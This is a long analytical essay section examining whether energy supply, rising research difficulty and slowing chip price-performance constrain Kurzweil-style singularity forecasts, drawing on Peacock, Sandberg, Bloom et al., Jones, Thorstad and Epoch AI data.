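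How much energy a singularity needs depends on what the word means. If it means output growing to infinity, it would need infinite energy unless each dollar of output took less and less energy to produce. An intelligence explosion needs only enough electricity to run the machines. Sandberg, in *Energy requirements of the singularity*, says nobody knows how much that is, because superintelligence might come from a few clever insights or from an enormous search through data.

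### Peacock's argument against Kurzweil

Kent Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, brings ecological limits to bear on the idea of an intelligence explosion in the near future. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technology can develop only while the biosphere is healthy.
2. Climate change, the exhaustion of resources and the loss of species are imminent threats.
3. Kurzweil and other singularity theorists greatly underestimate both the threats and technology's dependence on the biosphere.
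4. The AI that might rescue us is hypothetical, whereas human ingenuity has repeatedly produced the inventions that got people through earlier crises.
5. People should therefore keep developing information technology, but they shouldn't rely on AI to solve their ecological problems, and they should do everything they can to foster human ingenuity.

Peacock can grant that an intelligence explosion is physically possible, but he doubts that societies will stay healthy long enough to build the machines. His argument therefore depends on timing. A threat that an ecologist considers imminent could still leave chip factories running in 2045, so the argument is stronger against a singularity late in the century. *Save 2050* (2026) also links AI, urban growth and environmental tipping points through the energy and materials they share, but a shared supply doesn't by itself show which of them will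 give way first.

Kurzweil did consider energy. *Ray Kurzweil on future energy* (2005) reproduces a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* in which he accepts that people are rapidly depleting the easily accessible fossil fuels and expects renewable sources to supply most of the growth. But he also warns against removing so much carbon dioxide from the air that global warming turns into global cooling. This warning lends some support to Peacock's third premise.

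The fourth premise is itself an extrapolation from humanity's past record of ingenuity. Population and energy supply were both growing during that period, so Peacock, like Kurzweil, relies on a past trend even though the resources behind it have changed.

### The energy it takes to get energy

A plentiful new source of energy can still be a poor substitute if it takes a lot of energy to obtain. Energy return on investment is the energy obtained from a source divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If the return is E, the share of the energy obtained that is left for everything else is 1 − 1/E.

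| Energy return | Share left over | Total production needed to deliver 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 3 | 67% | 150 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,100 |

The rest of the economy is hardly affected if the ratio of energy produced to energy invested falls from 50 to 10. A fall from 10 to 3 cuts the energy left for other uses by about a quarter, and near 1 the source provides almost no net energy. LePoire puts maize ethanol close to that point, because fertilizer, farm machinery, transport and processing use nearly as much energy as the fuel contains.

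Published estimates of energy return on investment vary widely, mostly because analysts measure it at different points in the supply chain. *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels* (Brockway and colleagues, 2019) estimates a return of about 30 for fossil fuels as they leave the ground, but only about 6, and falling, for the petrol, electricity and other energy that consumers receive. *Meta-analysis of net energy return for wind power systems* (Kubiszewski and colleagues, 2010) reports an average of about 20 for working wind turbines.

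Solar power has caused the sharpest dispute. Ferroni and Hopkirk (2016), in *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems in regions of moderate insolation*, calculated that panels in places like Switzerland return less energy than they require. Raugei and colleagues (2017) replied in a paper of the same name that this calculation used outdated figures, counted some energy inputs twice and included inputs that analysts don't usually count for other sources. Their estimate was about ten times higher. For a fair comparison, analysts also have to decide how to count the energy used for batteries and backup power stations, which lower the return of solar and wind as their share of the supply grows.

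Petrol engines and electric motors also differ greatly in efficiency, so no single ranking settles the matter. But the claim that only fossil fuels can support an industrial society looks weak on these figures. The blog post *Singularity > Climate Change* (2010) called wind, solar and nuclear power "perfectly good high-net-energy alternatives", which still seems fair, at least for wind and nuclear power and for solar power in sunny places.

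### Substitution and two imagined histories

Energy also provides a test of whether resources replace one another as regularly as Kurzweil's paradigms do. In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti found that the shares of wood, coal and oil in the world's energy supply had risen and fallen along S-curves since the early 1700s. He extended the curves and predicted that coal's share would fall, oil's would peak, and the shares of gas and nuclear power would keep rising. LePoire reports that the shares have instead been stable since 1980, while total demand rose substantially, so a pattern that had lasted more than two centuries did not continue.

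To see what fossil fuels contributed to growth, LePoire imagines two alternative histories in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*. In one, coal, oil and gas never formed. He argues that history differs little until the late nineteenth century, because until then coal supplied less energy than wood. Railways run on wood, and Faraday and Maxwell still work out the laws of electricity. Then wood becomes scarce, as people cut down the forests of North America and Siberia, and they build dams and electric windmills. Radio arrives, but aircraft come late. So do computers, because in actual history the armed forces paid for early microelectronics to guide their missiles. Without a semiconductor industry there are no photovoltaic panels, so solar power relies on mirrors to make steam. Population grows more slowly without artificial fertilizer. Without fossil fuel as a bridge, people find it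 harder to move from old renewable sources to advanced ones.

Nobody can test such a story, and parts of it are guesses. A world short of fuel might have put far more effort into batteries. Even so, if wood was still the larger energy source worldwide until late in the nineteenth century, fossil fuel can't explain most of the acceleration before then. This also weakens Yakovenko's link between fossil fuels and population. England was an exception. It ran short of wood early, and its coal mines, its ironworks and the steam engines that pumped water out of the mines helped one another expand. Coal may therefore have mattered more to where industry began than to the world totals of the time.

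In LePoire's alternative history, governments adopt safer molten-salt reactors after the Second World War, and nuclear power displaces much of the fossil fuel. Energy gets cheaper, the climate warms less, and technological change may keep accelerating for another stage. But LePoire isn't sure it would. Technological change might be slowing for lack of energy, or because societies can't absorb new technology any faster. In the second case, extra energy would make the slowdown more comfortable but wouldn't prevent it.

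His own evidence points away from energy. He sorted a published list of discoveries in fundamental physics into twelve fields and found that together they follow an S-curve, with the fastest progress around 1925. World energy use has grown many times over since then, so a shortage of energy can't have caused that slowdown. (The result depends on who drew up the list, as Kurzweil's milestones do.)

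LePoire also finds a pattern in energy use per person. It rose from about 100 watts, the energy in a person's food, to 500 watts in the late Renaissance, 3,500 watts in the United States by 1860 and 15,000 watts there in recent decades. He compares these roughly fivefold increases with a constant from chaos theory, about 4.7, that describes how quickly a system passes through successive splits in its behaviour. This is weak evidence for a law, because the series moves from people in general to western Europe to the richest large country, and any 150-fold rise can be divided into three roughly fivefold steps.

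### Chaisson's energy flows

Scientists had linked complexity to energy for decades before the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson used the flow of energy to compare systems as different as stars, brains and societies. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. These are some of his values, converted to watts per kilogram:

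| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherers, 300,000 years ago | 3 |
| Farmers, 10,000 years ago | 10 |
| Industrial societies | 50 |
| Most developed countries today | 200 |
| Jet aircraft | about 3,000 |

Chaisson's figures for energy flow per unit mass rise steeply from stars to animals to societies, and he thinks this flow probably drove the change. He uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, so a takeover by machines would be one of many. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), he considers it unlikely to be more fundamental than the others. He distrusts forecasts and gives no date for it.

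Energy rate density gives some odd results as a measure of complexity. It places a jet aircraft far above a human brain. For societies, Chaisson divides energy flow by the mass of people's bodies and leaves out buildings and roads, which raises the figure. A wasteful computer also scores higher than an efficient one of the same mass doing the same work. LePoire accepts that a larger energy flow doesn't guarantee more complexity and points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts.

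Sandberg works out what would happen if energy rate density kept growing. All the energy that a machine uses ends up as heat, and a solid ball that cools only by radiating heat from its surface can be no larger than

R = 3σT⁴/(ρΦ)

where R is its radius, σ a physical constant, T the highest temperature it can stand, ρ its mass per unit of volume and Φ its energy rate density. Doubling Φ halves the largest possible radius. The ball's volume then falls to an eighth, so its total power falls to a quarter. A singularity of the kind that Chaisson's trend suggests could therefore be small, hot and local, and it wouldn't have to use much of the world's energy.

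### Less energy per computation

Kurzweil's main answer is that technology needs less and less energy to do the same job. He expected world energy demand to double by 2030, from 14 to about 30 trillion watts, while computing grew enormously. Demand has grown more slowly and is now around 20 trillion watts.

For computers he expected two large energy savings. Making components ten times smaller in each dimension would cut their energy use by a factor of a thousand. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, would cut it by a further factor of up to a billion. By the Landauer principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reversible computer avoids most of this heat, though it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors.

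Sandberg used Koomey's law, a trend in which the number of computations per joule doubles every 1.57 years. At that rate, ordinary computers would reach the Landauer limit around 2048, shortly after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Sandberg also found that the world's computing capacity was doubling every 18 months. The two trends nearly cancelled, so computing's total energy use was hardly changing.

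Efficiency gains no longer offset the growth in demand for computing. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17% in one year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. Even at that rate, the trillionfold saving Kurzweil described would take about eighty years, and the chips in today's data centres don't compute reversibly.

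Kurzweil expected the amount of computing to grow by more than the savings from efficiency. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) warns of an extreme rebound effect, in which efficiency makes a resource so much cheaper to use that people use more of it than before. AI's rising electricity use fits that description, although investors' enthusiasm could have caused much of the increase without any gain in efficiency.

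### Solar power on a curve of its own

Kurzweil also argued that sunlight could supply enough energy. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about ten thousand times as much energy as people were using in 2005, so capturing 0.03% of it would meet the demand of 30 trillion watts he expected in 2030. He thought nanotechnology would turn energy into an information technology, with costs that fall like those of computing.

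Ray Kurzweil was right about the price of solar power, but it fell because of a different technology from the one he described. In 2005 he put the cost at $2.75 a watt and said that solar would compete with other electricity below $1. By 2025 panels sold for around ten cents a watt, so the cost had halved about every four years. He had pointed to Nanosolar, a company that hoped to reach fifty cents a watt by 2006 with cells made from nanoparticles. Nanosolar closed in 2013, and manufacturers of ordinary silicon panels brought the price down by making them in huge numbers.

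Kurzweil's forecast of the quantity was less accurate. In 2008 he said that the use of solar energy was doubling every two years, which would multiply it by a thousand in twenty years and meet all of the world's energy needs. Solar panels generated roughly 12 TWh that year and, according to the energy research group Ember, a little over 2,100 TWh in 2024. That is a doubling every 2.1 years, close to his rate. But he badly overestimated the starting level. A thousand times 12 TWh is 12,000 TWh, about two fifths of the electricity the world used in 2024 and a much smaller share of all its energy. Growth has also slowed, and the latest doubling took about three years.

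### Data centres and the grid

The world can generate enough electricity to meet the demand projected for data centres in 2030. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and in *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the total.

Delivering electricity to the right places in time is harder, because data centres cluster together and companies can build them faster than the power lines that serve them. The agency found that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It estimated that these problems could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

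A delay of this kind slows growth but does not cap it. To get from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030, data centres have to add an average of 92 TWh a year. If grids could add only 70 TWh a year, as they did in 2025, the total in 2030 would be 835 TWh, and data centres would reach 945 TWh about a year and a half late.

### Limits on level and limits on speed

The physical ceilings on energy use are much higher. Sandberg calculates that if electricity use keeps doubling every 19.3 years, in about 300 years it will require all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Waste heat would become a problem sooner. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) estimates that if energy use grows by 2.6% a year, its heat alone would warm the planet by about 12°C by 2290, or by 2330 if all the energy is solar. Kurzweil cites a stricter limit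 from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who thinks people could use about 10¹⁵ watts without upsetting the Earth's energy balance. That is fifty times today's use, and growth of 2.6% a year would reach it in about 150 years.

These ceilings rule out a curve that goes to infinity, but they have little bearing on 2045. The dates for reaching them are also extrapolations. The 2018 paper compares its result with a 1975 calculation that assumed 7% annual growth and put the same warming two centuries earlier, in 2090. Even annual growth of 2.6% may be too high an assumption. *Ruthless Extrapolation* says that continued exponential growth already fits the energy-use data poorly, and Sandberg notes that energy use per person has stayed roughly level since the 1970s.

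Energy return can also limit the speed of a transition, because making a solar panel uses energy before the panel produces any. If panels last 30 years and return ten times the energy used to make them, each takes three years to produce as much energy as it took to make. A solar industry that ran only on its own output and doubled every three years would have to put about 69% of that output into new panels. With a return of 30, the share would be 23%. So far the industry has avoided this problem by making most of its panels with energy from other sources, mainly coal. The lower the return, the longer a fast transition will depend on fossil fuel.

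The amount of computing done equals the electricity used multiplied by the computations per joule, so the effect of a limit on electricity depends on efficiency. If data centres could add only 70 TWh a year while their efficiency improved by 40% a year, their computing would still grow by more than 40% a year. Energy would become a tight constraint only once efficiency stopped improving, as it must for ordinary computers at the Landauer limit. From then on, computing could grow only as fast as its electricity supply. Sandberg estimates that the world's total energy use doubles every 45 years, so the growth of computing would eventually slow to that pace unless computing kept taking a larger share of the world's energy or engineers had made reversible computers work.

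## Research effort and the rising cost of new ideas

Computers do more work per joule every year because engineers keep improving them, and the improvements take more engineers than they used to. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a nearly constant rate between 1971 and 2014, but the semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold to keep up that rate, which the transistor counts alone don't show.

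Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, looked for such growing inputs in several fields and in the US economy as a whole. They define research productivity as

growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men. This measure treats equipment spending as if it were spent on researchers, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less. Many growth models assume that research productivity is constant, in which case 18 times the effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. Density instead kept growing by about 35% a year, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

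| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
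| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The size of the fall depends on what counts as effort. For chips it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's research is counted as work on making chips denser. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel was a tiny new company in 1971. The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. The falls are smaller if research on pests and weeds is included, and by that measure the productivity of cotton research rose.

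The medical figures are the weakest. Bloom and colleagues had no record of spending by disease, so they counted published clinical trials and compared them with the years of life saved. Counting every cancer publication instead gives only a 1.2-fold fall in research productivity. Researchers can also publish more papers from the same amount of work, which would look like extra effort.

The result for the whole economy matters most for Kurzweil's argument. He expects every paradigm to run out, so he can accept that research on chips or maize gets less productive, as long as new fields make up for it. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy includes the benefits of every new field since the 1930s, from semiconductors to gene editing. Research productivity still fell 41-fold, so even with these new fields the economy needed far more research to keep growing.

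### Are ideas harder to find, or only percentages?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year by the end of that period, with 18 times the researchers.

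Guzey and colleagues also point out that the definition of an idea changes between fields. In medicine, an idea is defined as adding a fixed number of years to life expectancy, because life expectancy has historically grown that way. Crop yields have also grown by roughly fixed amounts, but in agriculture an idea is defined as adding a percentage to yields. If economists choose the unit to suit the past trend, the output of ideas will look steady in every field, and research productivity will fall wherever the number of researchers rises.

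This is a good objection to the title and to comparisons between fields. It matters less for what the paper implies about a singularity, because an exponential forecast needs constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and for chips and the US economy their answer is still yes. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd that anyone would expect otherwise. Doubling the density of a chip already 32 million times as dense as its 1970s predecessor is a much larger step than the first doubling.

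The figures for the whole economy also have problems. They measure output by productivity growth, which Guzey and colleagues reject as a measure of innovation. Productivity also rises when workers move to better-run firms, even if no one invents anything. The measure of effort includes spending on software, music, books and films, and leaves out research done abroad.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, add that research yields benefits over many years, so dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers makes little sense. But if effort grows at a steady rate, a fixed delay changes the estimated level of research productivity but not its trend. With effort growing by 4.3% a year and a delay of 20 years, every estimate would be too low by the same factor of about 2.4. The delay would distort the trend only if the growth rate of effort had changed.

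Other critics accept the slowdown but blame institutions. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen argued in 2020 that universities judge scientists by how often others cite them, which rewards safe work in crowded fields over exploring new ones. In 2025 Teresa Fort and her co-authors reported that American firms were getting more patents per researcher than before, and they looked for the cause of slower growth outside research. If either explanation is right, governments or companies could reverse part of the decline. But judging scientists by citations probably doesn't explain the figures for chips or seeds, since companies do much of that research and care more about sales.

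### Counting innovations per person

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted innovations instead of using productivity statistics. He took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then declined. By 2005 it was about seven a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600, and he expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

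Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, a fair complaint, although critics had said the same about his own milestones. Historians need time to recognize what mattered, so a history written in 2004 probably omits some important work from the 1990s. The futurist John Smart objected that more and more innovation happens inside machines and supply chains, where compilers of such lists don't notice it.

Dividing by population also hides the total number of innovations. Seven innovations a year per billion people meant about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. Huebner's count suggests that the average person contributes less than in the nineteenth century, which fits a rising cost of ideas, but it doesn't show that technology has slowed down overall.

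### Why growth depends on adding researchers

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had already built rising difficulty into a growth equation in 1995. Kremer's model of population used a version of it. In full it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas.

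φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Above zero, earlier discoveries help researchers. Below zero they make further progress harder, because the easy discoveries have gone. But helping is not enough for exponential growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is 1, the denominator is 1 and a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology advances, so the number of researchers has to grow too to keep percentage growth constant. When the number of researchers grows at a rate of n a year, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(1 − φ). With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, 1% more researchers each year support 2% annual growth in technology.

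The research figures give a rough estimate of φ. When λ is 1 and growth is steady, 1 − φ equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. The productivity of seed research fell by about 6% a year while crop yields grew by about 1.5%, so φ is about −3.

Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but they are one of the milder cases. Each doubling of chip density took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Research productivity still fell 18-fold because density doubled more than twenty times.

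The equation also implies that if research effort stops growing when research productivity has been falling at a rate d, growth t years later will be its old rate divided by 1 + dt. Chip density would grow by about 21% a year after ten years and 15% after twenty, instead of 35%. For the US economy, d is about 5.1% a year, so growth would halve in about twenty years and fall to a third in forty. An S-curve like those of Modis would describe this badly, because the slowdown is gradual and there is no visible ceiling.

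### One-time gains in American growth

In 2022 Jones used this approach to divide up American growth since the 1950s. Income per person had grown by about 2% a year, from these sources:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

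The first four sources can't rise forever. Nobody can spend a whole lifetime at school, and the share of a country's people who work or do research can't exceed 100%. "Better use of people's talents" includes law firms and medical schools ending their exclusion of women and black Americans, a change that can happen only once. These sources account for 1.7 of the 2 percentage points.

As these sources level off, growth should slow towards the 0.3 points that come from population growth, and then towards zero if population stops growing. Jones doesn't say that this is about to happen, and each source could keep rising for decades. He also describes forces that could counter the slowdown. China and India have only recently begun to train large numbers of researchers, many talented women never got the chance to invent anything, and AI might eventually take over some of the research.

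The exact shares depend on the model, especially the split between research and everything else. But schooling and employment have limits in any model, so the steady 2% growth came partly from gains that a country can make only once. A forecaster who extends that rate assumes that new gains will replace them, as Kurzweil assumes that new paradigms will replace old ones.

### The complexity brake

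In a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves used rising difficulty to argue against Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument in roughly these steps.

1. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
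3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, and science advances irregularly, not exponentially.
4. Copying a brain requires much of the same understanding, because a scan doesn't reveal how the parts behave.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent and isn't improving exponentially either.

The "complexity brake" supports steps 3 and 5. Allen and Greaves argue that each discovery about intelligence reveals more to explain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". In terms of Jones's equation, they think φ is low for research on intelligence.

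Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He repeated his argument from the small size of the genome, adding that much of the brain consists of the same cell patterns repeated many times. He also pointed out that software had improved greatly. Computers solved one standard planning problem 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

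The second part answers the claim that software never improves exponentially, though a single well-studied problem doesn't show how fast AI was improving. The first part is less convincing because a short genome can produce a brain that is very hard to understand, since the brain also depends on how cells develop and on a lifetime of learning.

AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had given too little evidence to settle the question, because they measured neither how fast brain science was advancing nor how far it had to go. Since then, AI has advanced fastest by the route in step 5. That counts against Allen and Greaves's pessimism about building intelligence from scratch, but it doesn't show that the brake was absent, since developers may have overcome it with far more resources.

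### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad uses "singularity" in the self-improvement sense. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may reach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. He gives five reasons:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinarily good evidence.
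- Good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond that nobody restocks.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work took no time at all, it would still run only ten times as fast.
- Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the time it takes to build factories, get in the way.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

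Thorstad expects machines to face the same rising difficulty as people, because it comes from the problems themselves. He uses this against two arguments for an intelligence explosion. In one, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and points to how much more Alan Turing could design than an average person. Thorstad replies that Turing is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

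The other argument comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Harris (2024) explains in *Summary* that Bostrom assumed a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If so, a machine that added its own growing effort would improve faster and faster. Thorstad answers that the industry had increased its design effort 18-fold.

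Thorstad is right about the history, but the correction changes the forecast less than one might expect. If a system's design effort rises in proportion to its own level, A, and λ = 1, Jones's equation becomes dA/dt = δA^(1+φ), which reaches infinity at a finite date whenever φ is above zero. Bostrom's assumption amounts to φ = 1. With the same initial growth rate, A takes only 25% longer to reach infinity under the value for chips (φ = 0.8) than under Bostrom's assumption, but it never does so under the value for crops (φ = −3).

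Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, made a similar point in the online discussion of Harris's summary. He wrote that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and extra output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He regards them as one reason for doubt, which supporters of the singularity hypothesis must outweigh with a strong argument. He also said that his paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy, but other participants saw little difference, because economists attribute most long-run growth to technology.

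The disagreement then depends on whether design effort would rise in proportion, and on that question Thorstad's fifth reason matters more than his second. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If the ability to design AI also rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially, the calculation above would fail.

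But the result depends on the scale, as it does for ideas about chips. Chess ratings are designed so that each 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Nobody has shown which scale is right for measuring the ability to design better AI, so the evidence from chess doesn't settle the matter.

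One participant in the discussion responded to the bottleneck argument by pointing out that developers can often substitute one input for another. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Another participant asked why bottlenecks hadn't prevented superhuman play at chess. Chess is a weak comparison, because a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Substitution is the better reply, but it works only while at least one of the substitutes can keep growing.

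### Better tools for research

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, accepts that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, but argues that science lets them build better tools for making harder ones. Galileo needed a telescope to find the moons of Jupiter, and nineteenth-century biologists needed good microscopes to identify the bacteria that cause disease. Today's researchers have gene sequencers and computers that can search enormous amounts of data. These tools come from earlier technology, so progress in one field can make discoveries easier in many others.

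Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from much the same idea, and Jones's equation also allows for it. Tools are part of A, and the more they help researchers, the higher φ is. Mokyr's argument is therefore a reason to expect a high φ, but it doesn't establish that φ is as high as 1.

Since the 1930s, researchers have acquired electron microscopes, computers and gene sequencing, yet research productivity in the US economy has fallen 41-fold. This suggests that better tools have not been enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Mokyr argues that productivity statistics miss much of the benefit people get from new technology, such as anaesthetics or free information online. Missing benefits could explain part of the fall, but to explain all of it, true productivity growth would have to be about 41 times the official rate, or well over 40% a year.

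Chip density doesn't have this problem, because transistors can be counted. Chip designers have had some of the best tools of any researchers, since each generation of computers helps them design the next. They still needed 18 times the effort. Their tools may explain why φ is so much higher for chips than for crops.

New drugs provide a small piece of evidence for Mokyr's view. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of drugs approved per unit of research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but then partly recovered, so that the fall from 1970 to 2014 was only 5-fold. Gene sequencing was getting much cheaper during the recovery, but a count of approvals can't show whether that caused it. Seven years is also a short period to judge by, since a drug often takes more than ten years to develop.

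## Chips, computing power and money behind recent AI progress

The falling price of computing, the trend Kurzweil relies on most, was sustained by the growing effort of chip designers. Computing should be the best case for his claim that new paradigms replace exhausted ones, since it is his main example and has the best records. AI is a second test, because developers have changed what they put into their models while the measured results kept improving. Both tests concern exponential growth, so they are relevant to "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense, which is about unpredictability.

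### Three ways to get more out of silicon

For about thirty years, chips got faster mainly because transistors got smaller. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly

P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. C and V each fall by k and f can rise by k, so P falls by k². The transistor's area also falls by k², so a square millimetre of chip uses no more power than before. With k at 1.4, each generation had twice as many transistors, switching 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat.

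Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors ran faster at lower voltages without producing more heat per square millimetre, ended around 2005. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1-volt cut in the voltage at which they turn on. This eventually left little room to lower the operating voltage, so another round of smaller and faster transistors would have doubled the heat per square millimetre. Desktop processors reached 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, and the fastest ones today run at less than twice that speed. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, so anyone who looked only at Moore's law would have missed the change.

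Manufacturers then used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The additional cores speed up only work that programmers can split up. If nine-tenths of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores run it only 6.4 times as fast as one core.

AI suits parallel hardware unusually well. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks down into millions of small independent multiplications. Graphics chips (GPUs) already did this kind of work for video games. Nvidia and Google later built chips with special circuits for it, and developers switched to less precise numbers, which need less memory and smaller circuits. The savings from lower precision are nearly used up, because going from 32 bits per number to 4 took three halvings and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit.

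AI chips are a weaker substitute for ordinary processors than transistors were for vacuum tubes. A transistor could do everything a tube did, but an AI chip is a poor replacement for an ordinary processor in most non-AI software. AI chips therefore continue the trend for AI but not for computing in general.

### Did price-performance keep its old rate?

When Kurzweil wrote his 2001 essay, the computation that a fixed sum bought was doubling about every year. It has since taken longer.

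| Period | What the figures cover | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2001 | Kurzweil's computers | about 1 year |
| 2006–2021 | 470 GPU models | 2.5 years |
| 2008–2022 | The best GPU of its time | about 2.1 years |
| 2023–2025 | All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 1.7 years |

The second row is an Epoch AI result as reported by the cloud company Hyperbolic. The third follows from a chart by Ponce, in which the best value on the market improved about 100-fold in 14 years. Epoch AI calculated the growth in the last row from chip sales, at 49% a year with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The rows use different measures. According to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), the long GPU series measures calculations at 32-bit precision, so it leaves out most of the gain from using less precise numbers. It also leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling.

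In the latest series, price-performance has not followed a smooth exponential. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A curve fitted to either period alone would have badly mispredicted the other.

Chip prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners but avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Some of the slowdown since 2001 may therefore come from having too few sellers rather than from physical limits.

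Computing has fallen far behind Kurzweil's 2001 formula, which gives about 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2025. If each 8-bit operation counts as a calculation, Epoch AI's average works out at about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. That is about 600 times less than the formula gives, or over 300 times less after allowing for inflation. If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year from today's level, $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain in the late 2030s instead of 2023, and that of the whole human race in the 2090s instead of 2049. Engineers did find successors to Dennard scaling, as Kurzweil's theory predicts, but these haven't maintained the old rate of growth.

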